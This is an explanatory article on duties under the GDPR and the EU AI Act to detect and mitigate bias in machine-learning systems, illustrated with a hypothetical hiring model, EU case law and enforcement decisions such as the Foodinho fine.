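# Duties to find and correct bias under the GDPR and the EU AI Act, and how machine learning can meet them while protecting privacy

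## What bias is, and which EU laws address it

Organisations use trained models to rank, score and select people who apply for jobs, loans or public benefits. Such a model can treat one group systematically worse than another, often without anyone intending it. Three bodies of European Union law address this bias. The equality directives forbid discrimination, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations may use personal data, and the AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, including strict ones for uses such as hiring. Both the GDPR and the AI Act push organisations to look for bias, but this often requires data on ethnicity, health or religion, which the GDPR in principle forbids them to process.

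A hypothetical company receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. The training data contain each former applicant's CV, address and employment dates, and whether the company hired that person. The model learns which features went with being hired. It then ranks new applicants, and recruiters interview those at the top. The model can be biased against an ethnic group even though the company has never recorded anyone's ethnicity, which its managers believe rules out such bias.

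### Where the bias comes from

Bias is a systematic difference in how a data set or a system represents or treats groups of people. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a law thesis from Vienna, traces bias through every stage of a system, from the first design choices to how staff use the output. Three sources of bias matter most for the recruiter.

One source of bias is unrepresentative data. If few people with foreign qualifications applied to the company in past years, the model has few examples from which to learn what a good foreign-trained applicant looks like, and its predictions about such people will be less reliable than those about everyone else. Deman gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app for collecting data on road conditions in Boston, which under-reported potholes in poorer neighbourhoods because fewer people there owned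 smartphones. Too much data about a group can also cause bias. If an employer watches some workers more closely than others, it will record more misconduct by them, and a model may treat the extra records as evidence that they misbehave more often.

The second fault lies in the labels, and a larger data set would not fix it. A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, here "hired" or "not hired". The company wants good employees, but its files record only its managers' decisions. If those managers rejected qualified applicants from an ethnic minority, the model treats the rejections as correct answers and applies the same pattern to new applicants. Deman describes a system at St George's Hospital in London that was built on past admissions decisions and learned to put women and racial minorities at a disadvantage. Even if past decisions were fair, the choice of what to predict can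 introduce bias. In an example Deman takes from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, an employer who defines a good employee as one who stays a long time will give lower ratings to groups that had higher turnover in the past, whatever the quality of their work.

Proxies are another source of bias. They are variables that correlate with a protected characteristic, a ground on which EU equality law forbids discrimination. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin, and a career gap can be a proxy for sex. This is why the managers are wrong to be confident. The company's files have no column for ethnicity, but names, postcodes, schools and languages together contain much of the same information, and a more accurate model is better at extracting it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, rejects "fairness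 through unawareness", the strategy of simply deleting the protected characteristic, for the same reason. In the recruiter's model, the labels contain the old prejudice and the proxies let the model reproduce it.

### Bias, discrimination and two meanings of fairness

Lawyers and computer scientists use some of the same words to mean different things. Bias, as defined above, is statistical. Meding (2025) observes in *It's complicated* that the AI Act does not define the word, and therefore borrows a 2021 European Commission definition: "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". That definition includes unfairness. The statistical sense is more useful for legal purposes because it leaves open whether a given difference is unlawful.

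Discrimination is a legal finding, which a court or another competent body makes by applying a rule to facts. EU law has two main forms of it, and the definitions are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive:

- Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation.
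- Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

If the company fed ethnicity into its model and the model lowered some applicants' scores for it, that would be direct discrimination. Meding stresses that direct discrimination requires no intent. A model that uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity is harder to classify. Deman thinks proxies fit indirect discrimination better, because a claimant can rarely show that the protected characteristic itself decided the outcome. But the company may then try to justify its criterion. For direct discrimination, the law allows only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement,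 although it is more lenient about age.

The word "fairness" has two unrelated technical uses. Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly. This fairness principle concerns how an organisation deals with the people behind the data. If the company told applicants that a person reads every application, but the model discarded most of them, the applicants could complain of unfair processing even if the model treated all groups alike.

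In computer science, a fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. Statistical parity, for example, requires the model to select members of each group at the same rate. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so the model must select the same share of suitable applicants from every group, and the same share of unsuitable ones. Some metrics are mathematically incompatible, so a developer has to choose between them, and Meding warns that a developer can pick whichever makes the system look fair. Meding also calls non-discrimination the closest legal counterpart to fairness in computer science. That seems right, so "fairness" in a technical paper does not necessarily mean the fairness principle in the GDPR.

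Bias can exist without discrimination. Suppose the company needs an interpreter between Polish and German and ranks applicants by a test in both languages. Applicants of Polish origin will probably do much better than most others, so the results will differ clearly between ethnic groups. But if the test demands no more than the job does, a court would have good reason to find the criterion justified. Ferrara similarly notes that the statistical parity metric flags a gap even when a legitimate, task-relevant feature explains it.

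Discrimination can also occur when selection rates are equal, so equal rates are weak evidence that nobody has suffered it. Suppose a recruiter at the company sees a highly placed applicant on the model's list whose surname suggests a Roma family, and for that reason does not invite them. This is direct discrimination against one person, and statistics on thousands of applicants will not reveal it. A model's averages can hide unequal treatment in a similar way. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise the same group on another, so that the averages are equal while individual members still face different rules.

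### Three bodies of law

The equality directives oblige member states to prohibit discrimination in their national law, and a rejected applicant would sue under that law. The areas the directives cover depend on the protected characteristic. For racial or ethnic origin, they cover work and vocational training, social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. For religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the Employment Equality Directive, covers only work and vocational training. Separate directives cover sex discrimination in employment (2006/54/EC) and in goods and services (2004/113/EC). A lender whose model disadvantages older borrowers may therefore fall outside the directives, though not necessarily outside national law, since member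 states may go further. For recruiters, the directives cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions for all of these characteristics.

Nationality is missing from the list, and both directives of 2000 expressly exclude it. This matters in cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Deman describes. The tax authorities used a self-learning system that treated applicants' nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch citizens higher scores. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. To challenge such a system under the Racial Equality Directive, a person would have to base the claim on ethnic origin, for instance by showing that using nationality put people of particular origins at a disadvantage.

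The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, protects people whose personal data organisations process. In the recruiter's case, these are the new applicants and the former ones, whose files serve as training data. An organisation needs a legal basis for processing their data, may collect only what its purpose requires, must keep the data secure, and must tell people what it does with them. None of these rules is a general ban on discrimination, but the GDPR's fairness principle and several of its other duties apply to bias. The regulation also limits the data that anyone can use to test for bias.

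The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is modelled on EU product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to make sure that products such as toys and medical devices meet set requirements before they sell them. The Act bans a few practices outright, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, demands transparency from some others, and leaves the rest largely alone. Deman concludes that such a law suits bias as a technical defect but not discrimination, which must still be judged under the equality directives. Meding sees the Act more as a mixture of product safety and fundamental rights, although the Commission's first drafts contained no explicit individual rights. On either reading, the laws apply side by side, so a company that has met every requirement of the AI Act can still lose a discrimination case. It also remains bound by the GDPR, which the Act leaves intact apart from two specific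 provisions. One of these, Article 4a, covers using sensitive data to address bias. Lawmakers added it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble presents discrimination as one of several harmful effects of bias.

### The recruiter's roles, and why its tool is high-risk

Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. The company is the controller because it decided to rank its applicants and chose the data to rank them with.

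Under the AI Act, a person's duties depend on their relation to the AI system. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions as amended. Under them, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. A deployer uses a system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The company built its model and runs it for its own hiring, so it is both a provider and a deployer.

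If the company had bought a finished tool, the vendor would be the provider and the company would be the deployer. The company would still be the controller for the applicants' data that it enters. If the vendor had trained the tool on personal data for its own purposes, the vendor would be the controller for that training. Moving abroad changes little, because the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output inside it. In *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the law firm Faegre Drinker warns American and British companies about this rule if they assess candidates based in the EU.

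Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The recruiter's model cannot, because under the classification rule in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 6*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work, and this includes ranking applicants.

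According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not change its class, even if a person takes the final decision. If a company splits a tool into modules that together influence the decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. These guidelines are not final, but both points follow closely from the wording of the Act. A high-risk tool is still allowed, but it must meet requirements, which for hiring systems apply from December 2027 according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

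### Measuring a difference between groups

The company still does not know whether its model disadvantages any ethnic group. To find out, it would have to compare how applicants from different groups fare, which requires some information on who belongs to which group. This could be a record for each applicant, an estimate from names or postcodes, or data that somebody else holds. Leaving ethnicity out of the files did not keep it out of the model, and it removed the simplest way to make this comparison.

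Applicants are in a worse position, since each sees only one result and has nothing to compare it with. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives hiring as an example of a decision in which it can be hard to assess whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone. The company can often compare results by sex and age using details applicants have already supplied. Comparing them by ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation is harder, because data that reveal these belong to the special categories in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, known as sensitive data.

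## Whether the GDPR requires organisations to look for bias

No article of the GDPR mentions bias, and none tells a company to compare how its model treats different groups. Data protection authorities have nevertheless fined organisations over discriminatory systems, and the Italian authority has fined a company partly because it had no measures for checking. The case for a general duty to look for bias combines several provisions. Its core runs as follows:

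1. Under Article 5(1)(a), a controller must process personal data fairly.
2. Processing that unlawfully discriminates against people is unfair.
3. Under Article 5(2), a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the principles in Article 5(1), including fairness.
4. A controller that has never checked its model for discrimination cannot demonstrate this, so it has to check.

Other provisions reinforce the argument, though some add much more than others. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, Article 25 requires controllers to build the data protection principles into their systems, Article 35 requires impact assessments for risky processing, and Article 22 restricts automated decisions. Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, explicitly mentions discrimination.

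### Fairness and accountability

The GDPR does not define fairness, so the premise that discrimination is unfair relies on an interpretation by the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities agree on common positions. Under the Board's definition, nobody may process personal data in a way that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the people concerned. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for the EU's own institutions, repeats this definition in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). The Board's 2020 guidelines also list regular checks of algorithms, and adjustments to reduce any bias found, as elements of fairness.

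Such guidelines do not bind courts, but the premise would be hard to reject even without them. It would be odd if a controller could break equality law and still treat people fairly. The Board's definition is also broader than equality law, because it covers processing that is unjustifiably detrimental to anyone, while the equality directives protect only certain characteristics in certain areas of life.

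Accountability places the burden of showing compliance on the controller, which, unlike a rejected applicant, can see everyone's results.

The step from demonstrating to checking is the weakest in the argument, because a controller can offer evidence other than a statistical test. The recruiter might list its model's inputs and explain why each one matters for the job. That could be convincing for a short, fixed checklist, but it is poor evidence for a model trained on past hiring decisions, because inputs that look relevant may also be proxies for protected characteristics. So the argument supports a duty to check for bias in some suitable way. The more a model learns from data and the more its output matters, the harder it is to meet that duty without comparing groups. The duty does not permit the controller to collect data on ethnicity or health, which Article 9 restricts.

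### Accuracy and data protection by design

A biased model does not necessarily breach the GDPR's accuracy principle, which concerns the data about a particular person, such as a date of birth or a qualification. In machine learning, accuracy means the share of a model's predictions that are correct. The EDPS calls this "statistical accuracy" to distinguish the two. Suppose the recruiter's model misjudges 10% of applicants with domestic degrees and 30% of those with foreign degrees. Despite this serious difference in error rates, every fact in every applicant's file may be correct.

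The two meanings of accuracy overlap when a model produces statements about people. If a program reads CVs and records "no degree" for applicants whose foreign university it does not recognise, it creates false personal data, which the company must correct. The EDPS warns that controllers who fail to assess statistical accuracy risk deploying models that produce such false data. A low ranking is harder to call inaccurate, because it predicts how someone would do in a job, and nobody can check that prediction if the company never hires them. The accuracy principle therefore supports a duty to look for certain errors that affect some groups more than others, but not a general duty to compare error rates between groups.

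Article 25 governs when controllers must act more than what they must achieve. It requires them to apply the data protection principles both when they choose how to process data and during the processing itself, taking account of cost and risk. If fairness includes not discriminating, the recruiter must deal with bias while designing its model and cannot wait for complaints. But if a court read fairness more narrowly, Article 25 would not add a duty to prevent discrimination.

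### Impact assessments

Article 35 is a stronger basis for a duty to look for bias. It requires a data protection impact assessment before a controller starts processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Those rights and freedoms include more than privacy, and recital 75 names discrimination among the harms that processing can cause. An assessment of a hiring model would therefore be incomplete if it left out discrimination.

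A controller must always carry out an assessment in some cases, including when it systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and relies on the evaluation for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this rule is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the recruiter needs an assessment even if its staff read every application and make every decision themselves.

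The controller has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. But Article 35 does not prescribe a statistical test, so a company could note that its model might disadvantage ethnic minorities and list some precautions without measuring anything. This would be a weak assessment for a model trained on past decisions, because the company would be guessing at the size of the risk it is supposed to assess.

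### Automated decisions and recital 71

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions in only three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Each exception requires suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include at least the right to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

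Article 22 does not mention discrimination. Under recital 71, a controller that profiles people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise errors, and prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status, or sexual orientation. The list omits sex and age. More importantly, recitals are not binding. Courts use them to interpret unclear wording in the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the articles. The question is whether "suitable" safeguards in Article 22 include preventing discrimination.

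The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. The agency told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

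The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave borrowers unprotected. The agency would escape Article 22 because it only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

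The judgment also gave recital 71 more force. The recital says that the controller "should" use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects. The CJEU stated that when national law authorises automated decisions, the safeguards must oblige the controller to do both. This statement covers only decisions authorised by national law, and the German court had not asked about discrimination. But Article 22 also requires "suitable measures" for decisions based on contract or consent, and there is little reason to read the phrase differently there.

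SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the court's reasoning seems to apply equally to a ranking used inside one company if staff follow it just as closely. If 2,000 people apply to the recruiter and its staff open only the top 100 files, the model has in effect rejected the other 1,900. The company would then need one of the three exceptions, which are hard to meet in hiring. To use the contract exception, it would have to explain why a contract with one applicant makes it necessary to reject others automatically. Consent is unlikely to work either, because regulators do not consider it freely given in recruitment, where the employer has so much more power, as Ruohonen notes in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024). Without an exception, the company must give its staff a real part in the decision, however well it has tested its model.

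Article 22, the provision that the Court has tied most clearly to discrimination, does not apply if the company's recruiters read every application and often depart from the ranking. Buchheister (2025), in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a study of decisions by public authorities, considers the article insufficient against discrimination mainly because it covers only solely automated processing. SCHUFA narrows this gap, since an organisation can no longer avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on a decision that the score determines. The article still does not cover systems that merely assist a decision-maker.

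### The right to an explanation

When Article 22 does apply, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The Court explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told CK little about how it had calculated her score. The information it did send her suggested her credit standing was very good.

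The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in their own case. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A controller that invokes trade secrets or other people's personal data must disclose the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

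If such an explanation shows a rejected applicant that she would have been invited with a different postcode, she has reason to suspect that postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. She still cannot tell whether the model disadvantages her group as a whole. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own, which would have allowed some comparison. The CJEU did not require such a list as part of the explanation. The judgment therefore creates no duty to test for bias, though a company has to understand its model's decisions to explain them, and may discover bias in doing so.

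### What authorities have enforced

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 over its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits system. The administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, although these did not affect their entitlement. In May 2018 its systems still listed about 1.4 million people as dual nationals. It had also used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, and as an indicator in the risk-scoring system described earlier. The authority found that none of this processing was necessary, so the administration had no legal basis for it under Article 6. It also found that using nationality to select people for scrutiny was discriminatory and therefore breached the fairness principle.

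This decision supports the premise that discriminatory processing is unfair, and extends it to nationality, which the equality directives of 2000 exclude. It is less relevant to a duty to look for hidden bias, because the administration had itself put nationality into the system and the authority did not need statistics to find it. The authority expected the administration to ask, for each use of the data, whether nationality was necessary and whether the distinction was justified.

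The Italian case comes closer to a duty to test. In its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, examined how the delivery company Foodinho managed its riders. Foodinho belongs to the Spanish company Glovo, and when the Garante inspected it in July 2019 it had 18,684 registered riders. Its system gave each of them an "excellence score", made up as follows:

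| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Work in hours of high demand | 35% |
| Productivity on the platform, such as accepting orders within 30 seconds | 35% |
| Ratings from customers | 15% |
| Number of orders delivered | 10% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% |

Riders with higher scores could book their working hours first. Negative ratings lowered the score, but positive ones did not raise it. Such a system could disadvantage a group. For example, customers may mark down riders with a foreign accent, and parents may be unable to work on busy evenings.

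The Garante found that Foodinho was taking solely automated decisions with significant effects, because the score determined access to work. Staff could correct a score after a complaint about a rating, but ratings were only one of many inputs. The Garante accepted that the contract exception applied but found a breach of Article 22(3), because Foodinho lacked suitable safeguards. Riders had no effective way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. The company had also not taken measures to check regularly that its algorithms' results were correct, that the data they used were relevant, and that the risk of distorted or discriminatory effects was as low as possible. The Garante cited recital 71 for this, more than two years before SCHUFA. It also criticised Foodinho for having no measures against discriminatory use of the ratings.

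The Garante did not establish that the score had disadvantaged women, migrants or any other group, but Foodinho's failure to check was enough for this finding. However, the Garante relied on Italian law as well as the GDPR. The Italian law gives platform workers the same protection against discrimination as employees, and forbids platforms from cutting riders' work because they refuse orders.

Foodinho had also breached Article 35. Glovo had decided that no impact assessment was necessary, and Foodinho argued that this was a matter for Glovo, which had built the platform. A preliminary risk document existed, but it did not mention profiling, and its section on measures to reduce risk contained only "N/A". The Garante held that Foodinho, as the controller, had to carry out the assessment itself, even though it could not alter the algorithm that assigned orders and could set only some local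 parameters.

The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and, according to Euronews (2021), ordered it to change its algorithms to avoid discrimination. The order also included measures to protect riders' right to challenge the algorithm's decisions, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Portolano. It is impossible to tell how much of the fine was for the missing checks, because the fine also covered breaches concerning privacy notices, storage periods, security and, according to Willkie (2021), employment law. The Garante based the duty to check for discrimination on Article 22. It used two provisions from the general argument for a bias duty to address other breaches, applying Article 5(1)(a) to Foodinho's unclear privacy notices and Article 25 to systems that gave too many staff access to riders' data.

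In a case similar to Foodinho, the Garante fined the delivery company Deliveroo €2.5 million and ordered it to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate, according to JD Supra.

### The Supervisor's guidance of 2025

The EDPS has stated a general duty most explicitly. In its November 2025 guidance, it interprets the fairness principle as requiring controllers to "identify, measure and mitigate" bias. The duty applies to controllers who develop, buy or use AI systems that process personal data, especially for decisions about individuals. Unlike the Garante in Foodinho, the EDPS bases the duty on fairness itself, so the duty applies even when a decision is not solely automated.

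The guidance suggests measures for each source of bias it identifies. For training data, an organisation can set quality thresholds, compare the data with the population on which it will use the system, and search for proxies such as postcodes. For the model, it can regularly audit and compare performance across demographic groups. The EDPS warns that a model optimised only for overall accuracy may perform much worse for a minority. The guidance also covers how people interpret the output. In its example, medical staff treat a disease score of 0.8 as a definite diagnosis when it is only a probability. Recruiters could make a similar mistake by treating a small gap between two applicants' scores as proof that one is better.

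Before buying a system, organisations should ask the provider for test results, including whether false positive and false negative rates are similar across groups. They should also ask about the make-up of the training data. If an institution cannot reduce the risks by reasonable means, the EDPS expects it to look for a different solution.

The EDPS wrote this document for EU institutions, which follow Regulation 2018/1725 rather than the GDPR. The two laws have matching fairness principles, so national authorities could easily adopt the same interpretation, but they do not have to. The EDPS also presents its measures as possibilities and warns readers not to rely on the document as compliance guidelines. For a private company, the document is good evidence of what a data protection authority considers sensible, but weaker evidence of what the law requires.

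### How far the duty reaches outside high-risk uses

Ruohonen places the duty to assess bias in the AI Act and cites the GDPR mainly for recital 71. That is understandable for hiring, but the Act's detailed requirements on bias apply only to high-risk systems, and many consequential systems are not on its high-risk list. For example, the list covers systems for life and health insurance but not car insurance, and it leaves out systems that letting agencies use to rank prospective tenants by anything other than creditworthiness. A simple formula with fixed weights, like Foodinho's score, may not count as an AI system at all. The GDPR applies to all of these if they process personal data.

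How much the GDPR requires depends on what the system does. If a car insurer's software refuses customers without meaningful human involvement, the insurer should check regularly for discriminatory effects. SCHUFA and Foodinho together make this duty fairly strong, and an authority could find a breach without proof that anyone had suffered discrimination. The duty is weaker if the letting agency's staff use a ranking but decide for themselves. The agency will probably need an impact assessment that covers discrimination, and it must be able to show that its processing is fair, but neither the CJEU nor the GDPR's text specifies that it must measure outcomes by group. A shop that uses purchase histories to choose which customers receive a gardening newsletter has little to check, because the choice hardly affects them.

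The possible penalties under the GDPR are the same whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. The maximum fine for breaching the Article 5 principles or Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching Article 25 or 35 is half that.

These duties fall on controllers, so a company that buys a ranking tool owes them to the people it ranks. It cannot excuse a missing assessment by pointing out that another company built the algorithm, as the Foodinho case shows.

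## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act explicitly requires a search for bias, though only in high-risk systems. Lawyers have to infer that duty from various parts of the GDPR. The provider has to do most of the work under the AI Act because it controls the data and the design. Deployers have fewer duties, but some must also assess how the system will affect fundamental rights. The company that built its own ranking model has to meet both sets of duties.

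### Examining the data for bias

Article 10 is the central provision. Paragraph 2(f) requires providers to examine their data sets for certain biases, and paragraph 2(g) requires them to act on what they find. These points are cited from the European Commission's online copy of the article, which shows the text as amended on 27 July 2026.

The duty covers training, validation and testing data. Developers fit the model to training data, tune its settings with validation data, and keep testing data for an independent check before release, according to the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the company has 40,000 old applications, it might use 28,000 for training, 6,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing, and it would have to examine all of them. A provider whose system involves no training, such as one built from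 hand-written rules, has to examine only its testing data. New applicants' CVs are "input data", which Article 10 does not cover.

Point (f) concerns "possible biases", so the provider must look before anyone has shown that a bias exists. The Act prescribes no method. For hiring records, a reasonable examination would count the applicants from each group, compare how often past managers hired them, and search for proxies. Since the Act leaves the word "bias" undefined, providers may disagree about what to look for. Deman points out that psychologists use the word for departures from rational judgement and statisticians for systematic errors, which call for different remedies. This matters less than it might seem, because point (f) selects biases by the harm they are likely to do:

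- They may affect people's health and safety. For example, a diagnostic tool trained mostly on images of light skin may miss tumours on dark skin.
- They may have a negative impact on fundamental rights. These include the right to non-discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose open list of grounds extends to social origin and property.
- They may lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, such as a hiring model's use of postcodes to the disadvantage of an ethnic minority.

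The fundamental-rights category is the broadest. The Charter prohibits age discrimination, for example, so a provider of credit-scoring software must examine its data for bias against older borrowers even where the equality directives do not apply.

Deman finds it unclear whether "likely" requires certain harm or only probable harm. Lawmakers can hardly have meant certain harm, because nobody could establish that before examining the data. The wording makes most sense if "possible" describes the bias and "likely" describes the harm it would do if it existed. The recruiter does not know whether its managers used to turn away qualified minority applicants. But if they did, a model trained on their decisions would probably discriminate, so the recruiter must examine the data.

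Under point (g), the provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it has identified. The word "mitigate" implies that some bias may remain. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum difference between groups. The recruiter might add examples from a neglected group, correct unreliable labels or remove a proxy. If the recruiter cannot do this without data on ethnicity or health, Article 4a may allow it to use that data under strict conditions.

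Point (d), which covers the provider's assumptions about what the data measure, also matters for bias. Deman sets it aside because it imposes no direct duty on discrimination. The recruiter would have to state that it treats "hired" as a stand-in for "suitable", and anyone checking its work could then ask whether past managers had hired the suitable people.

### Representative data

Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the system is intended to be used. Under Article 10(4), they must reflect the intended setting, such as its geography. A ranking model trained on applicants in Vienna may therefore need other data before a branch in Bucharest can use it.

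Deman criticises the Act for not explaining "sufficiently representative". Data can mirror a population exactly and still include too few people from a small group to test for bias. If 2% of the recruiter's applicants have foreign degrees, its 6,000 testing records will contain about 120 of them, of whom perhaps 30 were suitable for the job. If the model ranks 21 of those 30 highly, its success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 83%. That range is too wide for the company to tell a fair model from a seriously biased one. The requirement for appropriate statistical properties is therefore a good reason to collect more records from small groups than their share of the population would suggest. Article 10(3) helps because a combination of data sets may meet the standard even if no single one does.

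Whether a label is an "error" under Article 10(3) depends on what the provider says it measures, which is another reason the assumptions in point (d) matter. For example, "not hired" correctly records a manager's decision but may be a wrong measure of the applicant's ability.

### Managing risk and testing the system

Article 9 requires the provider to manage the risks a system poses, including those to fundamental rights, throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 9*, the provider must identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate further risks that emerge from data on the system's use, and adopt measures against them. It must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider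 is the first to judge whether it is. For hiring systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment (the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements) without an outside body.

The provider must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The recruiter might require, with 95% confidence, that the share of suitable applicants ranked in the top tenth differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. If the test then shows a gap of nine points, the company cannot switch to a metric that gives a better result without breaking the rule. This partly addresses Meding's worry that developers will choose whichever metric makes a system look fair. But a developer who knows the data well can still choose such a metric in advance, and Deman notes that the Act gives no guidance on the choice.

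Article 9 does not explicitly require a separate threshold for each group, but it would be a poor reading to conclude that 90% overall accuracy is enough. Providers must use the tests to identify suitable measures against risks to fundamental rights, and an overall figure can hide a high error rate for a minority. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm minors or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

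The article has two limits that could matter for bias. First, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Deman, following a legal commentary, argues that other risks drop out of the process. A vendor might therefore ignore the risk that a prejudiced recruiter overrules its model, but it would still have to address a proxy in the model. Second, the step that requires countermeasures mentions only risks identified from the system's intended use, not those that emerge from misuse or later monitoring. Deman accepts that this may be an editorial slip. The gap seems small for risks found through monitoring, because the process is iterative and a bias that the provider discovers in use becomes a known risk at the next review.

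### What the provider must document and disclose

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents, several of which concern bias. The documentation must describe where the data came from, how the provider selected and labelled them, and which metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also include dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable sources of discrimination. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, may use a simplified form.

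The deployer receives less information. Under the European Commission's copy of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state how the system performs for the specific groups on whom it is intended to be used, but only "when appropriate". Annex IV does not attach that condition to its item on group accuracy, although the whole annex applies only where relevant to the system. A vendor of hiring software will therefore usually have these figures, and it would struggle to explain why withholding them from employers was appropriate. An employer choosing between two tools should ask for them, because without them it cannot tell whether the tool with higher overall accuracy is worse for some applicants.

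### Feedback loops

The ranking model could easily create a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects the data it later receives. For example, 1,000 people might apply from each of two equally suitable groups, and the model might put 70 from group A and 30 from group B in its top 100. If recruiters interview these 100 and hire a fifth of the interviewees from each group, they will hire 14 people from A and 6 from B. The company records everyone else as "not hired". The hiring rate in the new records is then 1.4% for A and 0.6% for B, and a model retrained on them will use this difference to make predictions as if it reflected ability.

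Deman cites the example of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that it targeted Black residents of Oakland for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite comparable drug use. More patrols lead to more recorded offences, which appear to confirm the prediction.

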